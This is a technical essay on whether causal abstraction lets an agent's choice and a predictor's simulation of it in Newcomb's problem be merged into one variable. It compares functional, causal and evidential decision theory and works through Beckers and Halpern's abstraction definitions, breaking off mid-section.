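# Treating an agent's choice and a predictor's simulation of it as one causal variable

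## Newcomb's problem, causal models and functional decision theory

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed that an agent others can predict should choose as if its choice set the output of its decision algorithm wherever that algorithm runs, including inside a predictor's simulation of the agent. A causal model, the usual formal tool for working out the effects of a change, would normally have separate variables for the agent's choice and the simulation's output, since they are different events in different places. Causal abstraction is the formal account of when one variable in a coarser model can replace several in a detailed one. The question connecting the two subjects is whether the agent's choice and the simulation of it can count as a single variable.

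### The two problems

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing", choice 1) or both boxes ("two-boxing", choice 2). Before the agent chooses, a predictor forecasts the choice and puts the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if the forecast is one-boxing. After that, nobody can change what the boxes hold. Neal (2026) writes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus on the right choice.

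Newcomb's problem doesn't specify how the predictor makes its prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for a mental model of the agent, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. Neal argues that only an accurate simulation of the participant's thoughts could bring the predictor close to perfection. The simulation version raises the question of whether to treat the agent's choice and the simulation as one causal variable. Suppose the agent runs on deterministic source code and the predictor has a copy. The predictor runs the copy on the same inputs that the agent will later receive, reads the output and fills the opaque box accordingly. The same algorithm therefore runs twice, first when the predictor makes its prediction and later when the agent chooses.

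Write A for the agent's choice, P for the simulation's output, B for the content of the opaque box and W for the agent's winnings. There are four combinations of A and P:

| A (agent) | P (simulation) | B (opaque box) | W (winnings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 2 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| 1 | 2 | $0 | $0 |

The million depends only on P and the extra thousand only on A. An exact simulation of a deterministic agent always yields (A,P) = (1,1) or (2,2). The classic argument for taking both boxes also requires (2,1) and (1,2), in which the agent and the simulation disagree, even though these combinations never occur in the story.

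The twin prisoner's dilemma uses the same dollar amounts as Newcomb's problem but has no predictor. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent and its psychological twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Both know that they reason in the same way, and each must cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. If 1 means "cooperate", 2 means "defect" and P is the twin's choice, the table above also gives the agent's winnings here, except that its column for the box no longer applies. In effect, each player chooses between giving the other $1,000,000 and taking $1,000 for itself. The philosopher David Lewis observed in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure, although the twin, unlike the predictor, has winnings of its own, and neither twin needs to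 move first.

### The causal model

A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable that the model explains, an equation that gives its value from the values of its causes. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, separate these from background variables, whose values come from outside the model, and call a setting of the background variables a context. For Newcomb's problem one background variable is enough, the one that settles which source code the agent has. Let S be that source code, labelled by the choice it produces: S = 1 for code that one-boxes, S = 2 for code that two-boxes. The other equations are:

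- A = S
- P = S
- B = $1,000,000 if P = 1, and $0 if P = 2
- W = B if A = 1, and B + $1,000 if A = 2

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) explains that causation in these equations runs from the right-hand side to the left, so the two sides cannot be swapped. "A = S" means that the source code produces the choice, and changing the choice does not change the source code. A appears on the right-hand side only in the equation for W. This is the formal way of saying that the boxes are already full or empty.

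An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside. The intervention A ← 2 deletes the equation A = S, puts A = 2 in its place and leaves every other equation alone. Suppose the context gives the agent one-boxing code. Four calculations in that single context then produce all four rows of the payoff table:

| Intervention | S | A | P | B | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
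| A ← 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| P ← 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | $0 | $0 |
| S ← 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | $0 | $1,000 |

Under A ← 2 the agent takes both boxes, but its source code is still one-boxing code, the simulation of that code still outputs 1, and the million is still there. Setting S ← 2 instead changes both A and P, because S is on the right-hand side of both equations. A and P agree in every context without intervention, and can differ only if an intervention sets one of them separately.

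Beckers and Halpern also include in a model a set of allowed interventions, the ones "that we care about for some reason or other". The set might contain only interventions on variables that somebody can control. The equations do not determine this set, so the modeler has to choose it, and the choice matters a good deal for A and P.

### What each theory computes

Under all three decision theories, an agent should maximise expected utility, which these problems measure in dollars. The theories differ on which scenario the agent should use to evaluate each option.

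Evidential decision theory values an act by the expected winnings conditional on it, E[W | A = a], which is what the agent would expect to win on learning that it had chosen a. With an exact simulation, learning that A = 1 means learning that P = 1, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. The evidential agent therefore takes one box, and would do so even with a much less accurate predictor. If the predictor is right with probability R whichever choice the agent makes, one-boxing is worth R × $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. Neal calculates that one-boxing is worth more when R is above 0.5005. At the 99 per cent accuracy in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the values are $990,000 and $11,000. (Their evidential calculation prints $999,000 for the first value, apparently by mistake, since they give $990,000 for the same sum elsewhere.) An agent that is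 already certain of its choice gives the alternative probability zero, so it cannot condition on the alternative to work out its value. An agent that has read its own source code may be in that position.

Causal decision theory replaces conditioning with intervention and ranks each action a by E[W | A ← a]. Intervening on A does not change P, so the agent's probability p that P = 1 is the same for both actions. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so the causal agent takes both boxes. This is the dominance argument, in which (2,1) pays $1,000 more than (1,1), and (2,2) pays $1,000 more than (1,2). A predictor can follow the same reasoning, so p should be close to zero for such an agent, and the agent typically receives $1,000.

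Neal, who defends two-boxing in realistic versions of the problem, makes an exception for the simulating predictor. If the simulation is good enough to have experiences, someone choosing between the boxes cannot tell whether they are the participant or the simulation, and a simulation's choice causes the content of the opaque box. Neal concludes that causal decision theory then favours one box. If an agent cares only about the real participant's winnings and gives probability q to being the simulation, then with the payoffs above, one-boxing gains q × $1,000,000 and costs (1 − q) × $1,000, so it is better once q exceeds 1 in 1,001. A and P are still two variables in this argument, and the agent is unsure which one it is setting. The usual causal calculation assumes that the agent knows it is setting A.

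Functional decision theory also uses an intervention, but on the output of the agent's decision algorithm instead of on the physical act. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) summarizes the rule as choosing the output with the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm", where an instance is one physical process that runs the algorithm at a given place and time. The agent therefore chooses the a that maximizes E[W | output ← a]. In Newcomb's problem, setting the output to 1 makes A = 1 and P = 1, for $1,000,000, while setting it to 2 makes A = 2 and P = 2, for $1,000, so the agent takes one box. The idea goes back at least to Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), which represents the agent's decision as the output of an abstract computation that may occur in more than one place.

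The same calculations apply to the twin dilemma. The evidential and functional agents cooperate, as do their twins, and each gets $1,000,000. The causal agent and its twin both defect and get $1,000 each.

Evidential and functional agents have made the same choices so far, but Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish them with the smoking lesion problem. In this problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also, 99 per cent of the time, gives them fatal lung cancer. Smoking is harmless and worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. An evidential agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A causal agent smokes because abstaining cannot remove a lesion. A functional agent also smokes, because the cancer does not depend on its algorithm's output.

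Yudkowsky and Soares point out that renaming the variables turns the causal agent's graph for Newcomb's problem into its graph for the smoking lesion. If S is the lesion, A is smoking and P is cancer, the same arrows run from S to A and from S to P. A functional agent needs different graphs for the two problems, so it must have information that the arrows from S leave out, namely that the simulation computes what the agent computes and the tumour does not.

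### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares call the missing ingredient subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviours subjunctively depend on that function. Their example is a pair of working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both compute 6288 + 1048, and anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure of the other, even if the two machines differ in design. They also imagine the second calculator on the far side of the universe, built by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. The match would be just as reliable, so it doesn't require a shared history like that of most calculators on Earth, which descend from the same inventions.

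In functional decision theory, ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe in Paris who copies down a calculator's output would write something different if the output were different. Statistical correlation alone isn't enough for subjunctive dependence. Suppose the Parisian calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. The theory therefore treats the lesion, which is only correlated with the agent's choice, differently from the predictor, whose prediction depends on the agent's algorithm. When a functional agent imagines a different choice, it is supposed to change everything that subjunctively depends on its algorithm's output, and nothing else.

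Yudkowsky and Soares also use the calculators to answer the dominance argument. To compare (1,1) with (2,1), the causal agent imagines a different act but holds fixed the simulation of the procedure that produces the act. They liken this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. A causal decision theorist need not accept this argument, because calculators are physical objects and someone could change one calculator's display. The two sides disagree about whether a decision resembles that kind of tampering.

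Functional decision theory has no satisfactory account of what it means to suppose that a function has a different output. A function that outputs 1 on a given input does so of mathematical necessity, so an agent that considers another output is supposing something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap the main drawback of their theory relative to causal decision theory. They avoid it by taking a graph of the dependencies as an input, and they say that working out this graph from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, add that a full theory would also need a notion of similarity between algorithms.

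The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal, objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If an agent using functional decision theory may suppose that its algorithm outputs 2 when it really outputs 1, it can derive both that the opaque box is empty and that it holds a million. Schwarz asks why the agent should not instead suppose something contingent, such as being the kind of agent who chooses 2. Kocurek argues similarly in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that most agents do not know which algorithm they run, so "whatever algorithm I run outputs 2" could easily have been true. The impossible supposition is hard to avoid only for an agent that is certain of its own algorithm, as a program with access to its source code might be.

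Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant of this kind, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They argue that this does not avoid the difficulty. The predictor predicts the function the agent actually has, so the agent must imagine both having a different function and every prediction changing to match. Both versions therefore need a justification for changing A and P together.

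In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) consider twins with identical source code and show that whether intervening on one twin's policy changes the other's choice depends on what the intervention means. A policy is the rule that gives an agent's choice for each thing it might observe. Intervening on it could mean changing the physical result of compiling the agent's own copy of the code. The twin's choice then does not change, and the agent faces the problem as causal decision theory describes it. The intervention could also mean changing how that code compiles in all cases, which changes the twin's choice too, as functional decision theory requires. They call the first notion of causation physical and the second logical.

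Causal abstraction may give the second result using the ordinary, physical notion. If a coarser model could legitimately replace A and P with one variable, setting it would be an intervention like any other, and the agent would not need to suppose that a function differs from itself. Yudkowsky and Soares leave room for this, since they say they include the logical object on which both processes depend only to simplify the exposition. But functional decision theory treats A and P as changing together, while in the model above they are two variables in two places, and A ← 2 changes only A. We therefore still need to determine whether a single variable may stand for both.

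## When several variables may be replaced by one

Scientists routinely describe a system with far fewer variables than it has. A political scientist may treat a group of voters as a unit, and a climatologist may speak of El Niño without listing the water temperature at every point of the Pacific. But Beckers and Halpern warn against replacing three variables with their sum if settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. If (1, 4, 0) and (5, 0, 0) have different effects, a model that contains only the sum cannot correctly describe what happens when the sum is 5.

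Causal abstraction makes this warning precise by comparing two causal models of the same system, a detailed "low-level" model and a coarser "high-level" one. For Newcomb's problem, the low-level model has separate variables for A and P, and the high-level model would replace them with a single variable.

### The state map and the agreement condition

Beckers and Halpern illustrate their definitions with a vote. Each of 99 voters votes for or against a proposition, and the campaign for it can air either, both or neither of two advertisements. The low-level model has these variables:

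- X1 to X99, one for each voter, with 1 for a yes vote and 0 for a no vote
- Ad1 and Ad2, which record whether each advertisement airs
- T, the total number of yes votes

The context determines which advertisements the campaign airs and how each voter would respond to them. The high-level model sorts the voters into three groups of 33, such as older wealthy voters, soccer moms and young singles. It leaves the advertisements unchanged but replaces the 99 votes with G1, G2 and G3, the number of yes votes in each group, and replaces T with T′, which records only whether the proposition passes. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) reworks the example and writes out the equation for T′, which is 1 if G1 + G2 + G3 exceeds 49 and 0 otherwise.

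A state of a model is a setting of all its variables except the background ones. The state map, written τ, turns each low-level state into a high-level state. Here it adds up the votes in each group, copies the two advertisements and turns T into pass or fail. If twelve people in the first group vote yes, G1 is 12, whichever twelve they are. The map has to cover every combination of values, including those the equations never produce, such as 60 yes votes with T = 10. Every high-level state must also come from at least one low-level state. Otherwise the high-level model could contain possibilities with no basis in the low-level one.

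The agreement condition compares two ways of getting from a low-level context and intervention to a high-level state. One is to intervene in the low-level model, solve its equations and translate the resulting state. The other is to translate the context and the intervention first, and then solve the high-level equations. Both must give the same state:

τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

M_L(u, i) is the state of the low-level model in context u under intervention i, and M_H gives the corresponding state of the high-level model. τ_U translates contexts, and the intervention map ω translates interventions.

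Suppose that without advertisements the three groups would cast 20, 15 and 10 yes votes, so the proposition would fail with 45. The first advertisement would win over eight more people in the first group. In the low-level model, the intervention Ad1 ← 1 changes eight individual votes and raises T to 53, and the state map translates this into G1 = 28, G2 = 15, G3 = 10 and a pass. The other route is to intervene in the high-level model, whose context must contain enough information about the voters to determine how many in each group vote yes under each combination of advertisements. Setting Ad1 ← 1 there also gives 28, 15 and 10, which add up to more than 49, so the proposition passes.

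The equation must hold in every context, however unlikely. Beckers and Halpern started from an earlier definition by Rubenstein and colleagues that compares only probability distributions over states. Under that definition, the high-level model can be arbitrarily wrong about situations that the modeler assigned probability zero.

### How the state map fixes the intervention map

In the earlier definition the modeler also chose ω separately from τ. Beckers and Halpern object that a convenient choice of ω can hide real differences, to the point where two models with different causal structures each count as an abstraction of the other. They therefore derive ω from τ, as follows:

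1. Take all low-level states compatible with the intervention. For X3 ← 1 these are all states in which voter 3 votes yes, whatever the other variables are.
2. Translate each of them with τ.
3. Check whether the resulting set consists of exactly the states compatible with some high-level intervention. If it does, that intervention is the counterpart. There is never more than one. If it does not, the low-level intervention has no counterpart and ω is undefined for it.

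Under X3 ← 1, the other 32 voters in the group can vote either way, so G1 can be anything from 1 to 33. A high-level intervention either fixes G1 at a single number or leaves it free to be anything from 0 to 33, so none corresponds to X3 ← 1. Setting 32 of the 33 votes has no high-level counterpart either, because the last vote still leaves two possible totals.

Setting all 33 votes does have a counterpart. If twelve are yes votes, the states compatible with this intervention translate into exactly the states with G1 = 12, so the counterpart is G1 ← 12. All of the more than 350 million ways to choose the twelve have this same counterpart. Interventions on the advertisements translate into themselves, and T ← 70 becomes T′ ← 1.

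These three steps don't use the equations. An intervention without a counterpart may therefore still be possible and may have large effects. Suppose 49 of the other voters vote yes and voter 3 votes no. The proposition fails, and X3 ← 1 would make it pass. A campaigner for the proposition would have good reason to win over voter 3 if they could, but would need the low-level model to see why.

### Which interventions have to agree

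Beckers and Halpern define three increasingly strict kinds of abstraction. All three use the same agreement condition and differ mainly in which interventions it has to cover.

| | Low-level interventions covered | High-level interventions covered | Disjoint clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-abstraction | those the modeler allows | the counterparts of those | not required |
| Strong abstraction | all that have a counterpart | all | not required |
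| Constructive abstraction | all that have a counterpart | all | required |

A τ-abstraction is relative to a chosen set of interventions. In a strong abstraction, that set is not a matter of choice. A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction in which the value of each high-level variable depends only on its own cluster of low-level variables. The clusters do not overlap, but some low-level variables may belong to none, and the high-level model ignores these.

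Another of Beckers and Halpern's examples shows the problem with overlapping clusters. The low-level model is a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white, and the high-level model contains the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The two halves share a quarter of the grid. Making the whole upper half black also makes at least 2,500 pixels of the left half black, so the two counts cannot be set independently. They form a τ-abstraction if the modeler allows only interventions that set both together, but they do not form a strong τ-abstraction. Disjoint clusters avoid this problem because setting one cluster places no limit on the values of another.

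The original version of the voting example allowed interventions only on the advertisements. Beckers and Halpern note that adding further interventions makes it a constructive abstraction. Lorenz and Tull do this, treating each group of voters as a cluster and working through the agreement condition for an intervention on G1.

### The test for a cluster

The agreement condition implies a simpler test for whether a cluster is acceptable. Suppose a high-level variable Y stands for a cluster, and two joint settings of the cluster, c and c′, both translate into Y = y. Setting the cluster to c and setting it to c′ then have the same counterpart, Y ← y. In any one context, the high-level model has only one result for Y ← y, so both low-level interventions must lead to that result. In other words, *joint settings of a cluster that share a high-level value must have the same effects on everything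 else in the high-level model.*

One variable can replace the votes in each group because T is a plain sum. But suppose voter 3 chairs the meeting and has a vote that counts twice. The first group can reach G1 = 12 with or without the chair's vote, adding 13 to the total with it and 12 without it. If the other groups cast 37 yes votes, the proposition passes with 50 in the first case and fails with 49 in the second. The high-level model has G1 = 12 in both cases, so it cannot return both results.

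One way to repair the model is to change the state map, for example by counting the chair twice in G1 or giving the chair a separate variable. Another is to keep the faulty count and allow interventions only on the advertisements. The context and the advertisements then determine the chair's vote, so the equation for T′ can compute the correct total from them. This gives a valid τ-abstraction, but only because it excludes interventions that set the first group's votes directly.

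*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) describes the same requirement in a climate model by Chalupka and colleagues. The low-level model has wind speeds and sea surface temperatures at many places in the equatorial Pacific. The high-level model has one variable for the wind pattern and one for the temperature pattern, with El Niño as one of its values. Chalupka and colleagues required an intervention on the wind variable to have a well-defined effect on the temperature variable, no matter how the individual wind speeds were set to carry it out.

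According to Beckers and Halpern, clustering makes sense only if the low-level variables "work the same way" under the allowed interventions. Despite that wording, the formal condition does not require the members of a cluster to resemble one another. In Lorenz and Tull's version of the vote, each voter can respond differently to the advertisements, and the group is still a legitimate cluster because only the number of yes votes matters afterwards. It is also not enough for the members always to agree when left alone, as A and P do, because the condition also covers values imposed from outside.

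*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) breaks constructive abstraction into three operations, which amount to dropping variables, merging variables and merging values. Merging a group's 33 votes gives one variable with 2^33 values (about 8.6 billion), one for each way the group can vote. This step loses no information, so it cannot fail the test. The test becomes harder to pass when the modeler merges those values into the 34 possible totals. Merging A and P into a single variable with four values, one for each row of the payoff table, would also lose no information, so the difficulty is in reducing the four values to two.

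### Missing counterparts and stipulated exclusions

Some interventions, such as X3 ← 1, are left out of the comparison because the state map gives them no high-level counterpart. Beckers and colleagues describe these as only partial interventions on a high-level variable. The high-level model gives no prediction for them, so the two models cannot be checked for agreement on these interventions. The modeler is still partly responsible for the omission, because the modeler chose the state map.

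A modeler can also exclude an intervention that has a high-level counterpart. Beckers and Halpern's example is an object in the earth's gravitational field. The low-level model has variables for the object's velocity, height and mass, and the high-level model has variables for its kinetic and potential energy. For any positive mass, suitable velocities and heights can produce every combination of energies. Setting the mass therefore leaves every high-level state possible, and by the three steps above its counterpart is the empty intervention, which changes nothing.

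But setting the mass changes the energies. An object with velocity 1, height 1 and mass 1 has a kinetic energy of 0.5 and a potential energy of 9.81. Setting its mass to 2 doubles both, while the empty intervention changes neither. The agreement condition fails, so the energies are not a strong abstraction of the low-level model. Beckers and Halpern restore agreement by allowing only the empty intervention and interventions that set all three variables together. They call the result sensible and useful, but the only reason they give for excluding interventions on the mass alone is that the abstraction then works.

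Beckers and Halpern go further in an example with three independent variables, X1, X2 and X3, each 0 or 1. The high-level variable Y1 is 1 if X1 or X3 is 1, and Y2 is 1 if X2 or X3 is 1. Setting both X1 and X2 to 0 has no high-level counterpart, because Y1 and Y2 are then either both 0 or both 1, depending on X3, and no high-level intervention leaves exactly those two states open. Setting X3 to 0 corresponds to the empty intervention, but this breaks the agreement between the two levels. In a context where only X3 is 1, doing nothing gives Y1 = Y2 = 1, while X3 ← 0 gives Y1 = Y2 = 0. Beckers and Halpern obtain a τ-abstraction by allowing only interventions that include X3 ← 0, which rules out even leaving the system alone. The high-level model is then correct when X3 is held at 0, but may be wrong when nobody intervenes. Lorenz and Tull's version of strong abstraction does not permit this,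 because the allowed interventions must include the empty one.

Leaving out an intervention is not always suspicious. The original voting example left out interventions on whole groups, although these have counterparts, and restoring them does no harm because they satisfy the agreement condition. Restoring the mass interventions, however, destroys the abstraction. A modeler can therefore test whether an exclusion matters by restoring the intervention and checking the agreement condition again. If the condition fails, the abstraction depends on the exclusion, which then needs a justification from outside the two models.

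The definitions allow for such a justification but don't supply one. Beckers and Halpern mention interest and control as reasons to allow only some interventions, and Beckers and colleagues also name feasibility. They add that some high-level interventions may not be meaningful, such as changing the temperature of an ideal gas while holding its pressure and volume constant. A model's error about an infeasible intervention will never mislead anyone who acts on the model, but an error about an intervention that merely doesn't interest the modeler may mislead somebody else.

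Researchers who study neural networks often test only the settings of a cluster that the network itself produces on some input. Their reason is more practical, since they may be unable to test every possible setting. Lorenz and Tull call the resulting relation interchange abstraction and describe it as weaker than constructive abstraction. For a cluster of A and P, the low-level model produces only the settings (1,1) and (2,2) by itself, so testing only those would leave out every case in which the agent and the simulation disagree. But the difficulty that motivates the restriction doesn't arise in a model with two possible choices, where the cluster has only four settings.

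Lorenz and Tull also remark that there is no consensus on which notion of abstraction suits which situation, so it would be hard to settle the case of A and P by appealing to an established standard. Whether A ← 2 has no counterpart, or has one and must be excluded, depends on how the state map treats states in which A and P differ.

### Distance, overlap and cycles

Under these definitions, whether variables can share a cluster depends only on the effects of setting them, not on where they are located. The voters in a group can live anywhere, and the wind variable in the climate model combines measurements from across the equatorial Pacific. Distance alone therefore doesn't prevent a computation in the agent's head and one in the predictor's machine from sharing a cluster.

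Recent work mostly keeps the clusters disjoint. Lorenz and Tull require this for constructive abstraction, which they regard as perhaps the paradigmatic notion. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) distinguishes between clusters of variables, which become high-level variables, and clusters of values, which become high-level values. It cautions that clustering too many values can lose information.

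The main reason to relax disjointness comes from neural networks, where a single concept may be spread over many neurons and each neuron may contribute to several concepts. Geiger and colleagues first translate the network into new variables without losing information, then group the new variables into disjoint clusters. Lorenz and Tull formalize the same two-step procedure. An overlap in the original variables is therefore acceptable if a change of variables removes it.

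Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps under a few minor technical conditions. In *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, Wentworth disputes this with a model that shuffles some of its variables and records the shuffle in another variable. The high-level model restores their order, so each restored variable depends on the record of the shuffle, and their clusters cannot be disjoint. (An earlier counterexample, which treated a fluid as an abstraction of its particles, turned out not to be a τ-abstraction.) *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) also presents strong abstractions that are not constructive. Because Beckers and Halpern did not specify the technical conditions, these examples may not refute every version of the conjecture, but they suggest that disjoint clusters are a requirement beyond strong abstraction. A and P meet this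 requirement because they are distinct variables and neither has to belong to any other cluster.

Clustering variables can cause problems because of their causal order, though not because of the distance between them. Suppose voter 1 votes early, the campaign chooses its advertisements in response, and the advertisements then influence voter 2. A cluster containing both voters would be both a cause and an effect of the advertisements, so the high-level model would contain a cycle. Some approaches forbid this, but *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (2025) develops rules for causal reasoning that allow cycles between clusters. In the model of Newcomb's problem, no variable is both an effect of P and a cause of A, because the agent cannot see into the opaque box before choosing. Clustering A and P therefore creates no cycle.

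## Merging the agent's choice with the predictor's simulation

Merging A and P puts them in one cluster, represented by a single high-level variable X. X has two values, 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, and setting X is supposed to set both the agent's choice and the simulation's output. The merge fails if the comparison between the two models includes interventions that make A and P differ. It succeeds if the modeler excludes those interventions and every context in which the simulation errs on its own. This derivation applies Beckers and Halpern's definitions, but their paper does not discuss Newcomb's problem.

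### The high-level model

The low-level model is the one with S, A, P, B and W. The high-level model has S, X, B and W, with these equations:

- X = S
- B = $1,000,000 if X = 1, and $0 if X = 2
- W = B if X = 1, and B + $1,000 if X = 2

The high-level model keeps the source code S and the box B because dropping either would break strong abstraction for reasons unrelated to the merge. Without S, the intervention S ← 2 would leave every high-level state possible, so its high-level counterpart would be the empty intervention, which changes nothing. But S ← 2 changes the choice, the box and the winnings. Dropping B causes the same problem with B ← $0, which changes the winnings. With both variables kept, any failure of strong abstraction comes from merging A and P.

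The state map copies S, B and W and translates the pair (A,P) into a value of X. It sends (1,1) to 1 and (2,2) to 2. A state map must translate every combination of values, so it must also assign values to (2,1) and (1,2), which an exact simulation never produces. Each of these two pairs can go to either of X's two values, so there are four possible state maps.

### All four state maps fail

The intervention (A,P) ← (2,1) makes the agent take both boxes and the simulation output 1. In the low-level model, the million is then in the box and the agent wins $1,001,000. The high-level counterpart of this intervention is X ← 1 or X ← 2, depending on the state map. But X ← 1 is also the counterpart of (A,P) ← (1,1) and X ← 2 of (A,P) ← (2,2), so they must yield $1,000,000 and $1,000 respectively. Neither yields $1,001,000. Rewriting the high-level equations can't help, because the two matching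 interventions already fix what X ← 1 and X ← 2 must produce. The intervention (A,P) ← (1,2) fails in the same way, because it pays $0 and no setting of X does.

The four maps differ in how far off they are:

| State map | (2,1) becomes | (1,2) becomes | Error in W for (A,P) ← (2,1) | Error in W for (A,P) ← (1,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X copies A | 2 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| X copies P | 1 | 2 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
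| X = 1 if either is 1 | 1 | 1 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| X = 1 only if both are 1 | 2 | 2 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Letting X copy P works best. The high-level model then always gets the content of the box right and is off by only $1,000 in the winnings. A two-boxer would still object to this error, because that $1,000 is the entire case for taking both boxes.

Interventions on A alone or P alone fail too. A ← 2 has a high-level counterpart, so it stays in the comparison, unlike the intervention that made one voter vote yes in the voting example. If the state map sends (2,1) to 2, every state with A = 2 has X = 2, and the counterpart is X ← 2. If the map sends (2,1) to 1, states with A = 2 can have either value of X, and the counterpart is the empty intervention. Neither counterpart matches A ← 2 in the context where the agent has one-boxing code. A ← 2 pays $1,001,000 there, while X ← 2 pays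 $1,000 and the empty intervention pays $1,000,000. By the same reasoning, A ← 1, P ← 1 and P ← 2 also have counterparts, and each gives a different payoff from its counterpart in one of the two contexts.

*Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) compares only interventions that set whole clusters. This excludes A ← 2, which sets A but not P. But (A,P) ← (2,1) sets both variables, so it is still included, and it is enough to make the merge fail. The merge therefore fails whether or not partial interventions are counted.

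Another response is to accept that X ← 1 is ambiguous and average over its possible meanings. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* proposes this for cases where settings with the same high-level value have different effects. Its example merges two cheap insurance plans into one value, "cheap", although insurers approve 90 per cent of claims under one and 10 per cent under the other. An intervention that sets the plan to "cheap" then stands for a probability distribution over the two.

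If X copies A, the same treatment makes X ← 1 a mixture of (1,1) and (1,2), and X ← 2 a mixture of (2,1) and (2,2). If (1,1) has weight u in the first mixture and (2,1) has weight v in the second, one-boxing is worth u × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + v × $1,000,000. If the weights match the pairs an exact simulation produces, then u = 1 and v = 0. This is the evidential calculation, and it favours one-boxing. If we instead take the simulation's output as settled whatever the agent does, then u = v and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, as in the causal calculation. Averaging therefore makes the merged variable well defined, but the evidential and causal calculations still disagree about the weights.

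### How many values X needs

Merging two events into one two-valued variable is sometimes sound, even when they are far apart in time. Xia and Bareinboim describe a cancer drug taken in two doses, a month apart. They replace the two doses with one treatment variable, which is 1 if the patient took both and 0 otherwise. In their model, the doses affect recovery only through whether the patient took both, so the other three combinations have the same effect and can share a value.

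The drug example also shows that a high-level model can match the observed data and still mispredict the effect of an intervention. Xia and Bareinboim's first high-level model reproduces the observed frequencies, including the 85 per cent recovery rate among patients who took both doses. But it also implies that 85 per cent would recover if everyone were given both doses, while in the low-level model only 50 per cent would. The figures differ because, in the low-level model, wealthy patients are more likely to take both doses and only they benefit from them. A better equation for recovery fixes this while keeping the merged variable. In Newcomb's problem, no equation can fix the merged model, because the problem lies in which values the merge combines.

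Xia and Bareinboim's cholesterol example is closer to the Newcomb case. LDL cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease and HDL cholesterol lowers it. Adding the two gives a total of 1 for someone with only LDL, whose probability of heart disease is 0.9, and also for someone with only HDL, whose probability is 0.1. No high-level model can assign both probabilities to a total of 1. Xia and Bareinboim repair the abstraction by replacing the sum with the difference, which groups people who have both forms with people who have neither. This works because those two combinations have the same effect in their simplified model.

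Newcomb's problem cannot be regrouped this way. The four settings of (A,P) pay $1,000,000, $1,000, $1,001,000 and $0. These payoffs all differ, so no two settings can share a value of X. Adding a third value of X for "mismatch" would still combine the settings that pay $1,001,000 and $0. A constructive abstraction that clusters A with P and keeps W therefore needs a four-valued X, which only renames the pair.

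The four-valued X does not settle the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers, because the agent can still change A alone. A ← 2 now corresponds to giving X a new equation, X = (2, S), rather than fixing X at one value, because both (2,1) and (2,2) remain possible. Replacing a variable's equation with another equation instead of a constant is called a soft intervention. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the same form. Its low-level model adds two one-bit numbers and stores the result in two binary digits, and its high-level model has one variable for the sum. Fixing the last digit at 1 gives the sum a new equation, which still depends on the numbers being added. Similarly, when the agent has one-boxing code, X = (2, S) gives X = (2,1) and winnings of $1,001,000, just as A ← 2 does in the original model.

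X needs four values because the high-level model includes the winnings, W. If the model left out W and kept only S, X and B, X could copy P with two values and the result would be a constructive abstraction, because only P affects the box. But A would then make no difference to anything in the model, and X would represent only the simulation's output, so an agent could not use the model to decide what to do.

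### Allowing only matching interventions

We now return to the two-valued X and allow only three low-level interventions: the empty intervention, (A,P) ← (1,1), and (A,P) ← (2,2). The last two are synchronized interventions, since they set both instances to the same output. To be a τ-abstraction, the restricted merge must satisfy all three clauses of Beckers and Halpern's definition.

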